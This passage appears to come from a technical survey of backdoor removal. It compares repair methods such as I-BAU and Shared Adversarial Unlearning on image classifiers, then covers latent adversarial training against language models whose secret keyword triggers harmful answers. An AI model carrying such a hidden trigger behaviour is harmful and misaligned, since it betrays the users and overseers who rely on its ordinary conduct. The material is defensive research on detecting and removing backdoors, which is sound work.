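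BadNets was the hardest backdoor to erase without clean data because a few patched images left in the sample can preserve it. Niu and colleagues' later version adds an existing data filter, averages the weights from successive rounds, and trains the network to unlearn the images it identifies as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it reduced BadNets' success rate to 1.44%, with 93.34% clean accuracy. Much of the improvement in detection came from the existing filter, which found 488 of 500 BadNets images by itself, compared with 455 for the original ranking by logits and 499 for the combined method.

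Niu and colleagues also reran the original method without clean data. The BadNets attack succeeded 3.41% of the time and clean accuracy was 87.91%, compared with 11.30% and 94.02% in the original paper. The results evidently depend on the set-up, so a small difference between two repair methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### One perturbation for every image

Adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image, but a fixed trigger has to work on all of them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore search for a single perturbation that raises the average loss on a set of clean images. Their method, I-BAU, solves

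minimise over θ the maximum over δ of the average of J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 10

The search uses the correct labels, so the defender doesn't have to know which class the attacker chose. The L2 budget of 10 is twenty times a typical budget for adversarial training. Zeng and colleagues found that a budget this large had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy, presumably because one fixed pattern can't erase the content of every picture. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, the budget is more than large enough to include the checkerboard patch from the section on backdoors, which has an L2 size of 2.6.

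Simply alternating between finding a shared perturbation and training against it gave erratic results. Like ordinary adversarial training, that approach treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights. I-BAU adds a correction for how the perturbation would change along with the weights. If H is the average loss, the gradient it uses is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ·∂H/∂δ

At a maximum inside the budget, ∂H/∂δ is zero and the correction disappears. In practice the search stops early, so the correction matters, but I-BAU can then only approximate dδ/dθ.

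Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. I-BAU reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 98.28% to 12.30%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.94% to 83.35%. Across seven single-target backdoors, the success rate after repair ranged from 3.42% to 18.30%. Random guessing would choose the target class about 10% of the time.

The method needed surprisingly little clean data. These are the results for a watermark trigger:

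| Clean images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.96% | 84.92% |
| 5,000 | 3.42% | 83.58% |
| 2,500 | 6.96% | 82.21% |
| 500 | 5.20% | 80.07% |
| 100 | 4.00% | 76.9% |

I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds to bring the success rate below 20% on CIFAR-10. But Zeng and colleagues reported their main CIFAR-10 results from the point where clean accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing defence, so a defender with only one method would need another rule for when to stop.

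I-BAU has done worse in other researchers' tests. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, Niu and colleagues found that after I-BAU, BadNets still succeeded 32.0% of the time and a blended trigger succeeded 55.77% of the time. Fine-tuning on a separate adversarial example for each image, with the same clean data, left both rates below 2%.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) reports a test in which I-BAU failed, leaving the BadNets attack with a success rate of 99.9%. The paper's own method also repairs a model with a small clean dataset. It finds adversarial examples that fool both the original backdoored model and the model under repair, then trains the model under repair to stop making these shared mistakes. In the same test, this reduced BadNets' success rate from 99.98% to 0.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 45.4% to 39.95%.

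The repair cut the attack's success rate to zero, so the attacker could no longer choose the model's answer, but the trigger patch still caused mistakes. The repaired model classified only 6.27% of triggered images correctly, far below its accuracy on clean ones.

### Language models

A language model's input is text, which can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's internal activations, which are continuous numbers. The defender searches for a change to the activations that makes the model behave badly, then trains the model to behave well despite that change.

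*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tests latent adversarial training on five language models with backdoors that make them give harmful answers when a prompt contains a secret keyword. The defender doesn't know the keyword and has only a rough idea of the harmful behaviour, taken from a separate set of harmful texts. During training, the defender perturbs the activations in four of the model's layers and teaches the model to prefer the harmless answer. Earlier work had found that ordinary adversarial training often failed to remove a language model's backdoor. This method was comparatively very successful at removing the backdoors from all five models.

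The defender needs examples of good and bad answers, much as I-BAU needs clean images. It also helps to know roughly what the backdoor does, which the defender of an image classifier usually doesn't. A more recent paper, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), proposes using shared internal structures to detect and mitigate backdoors.
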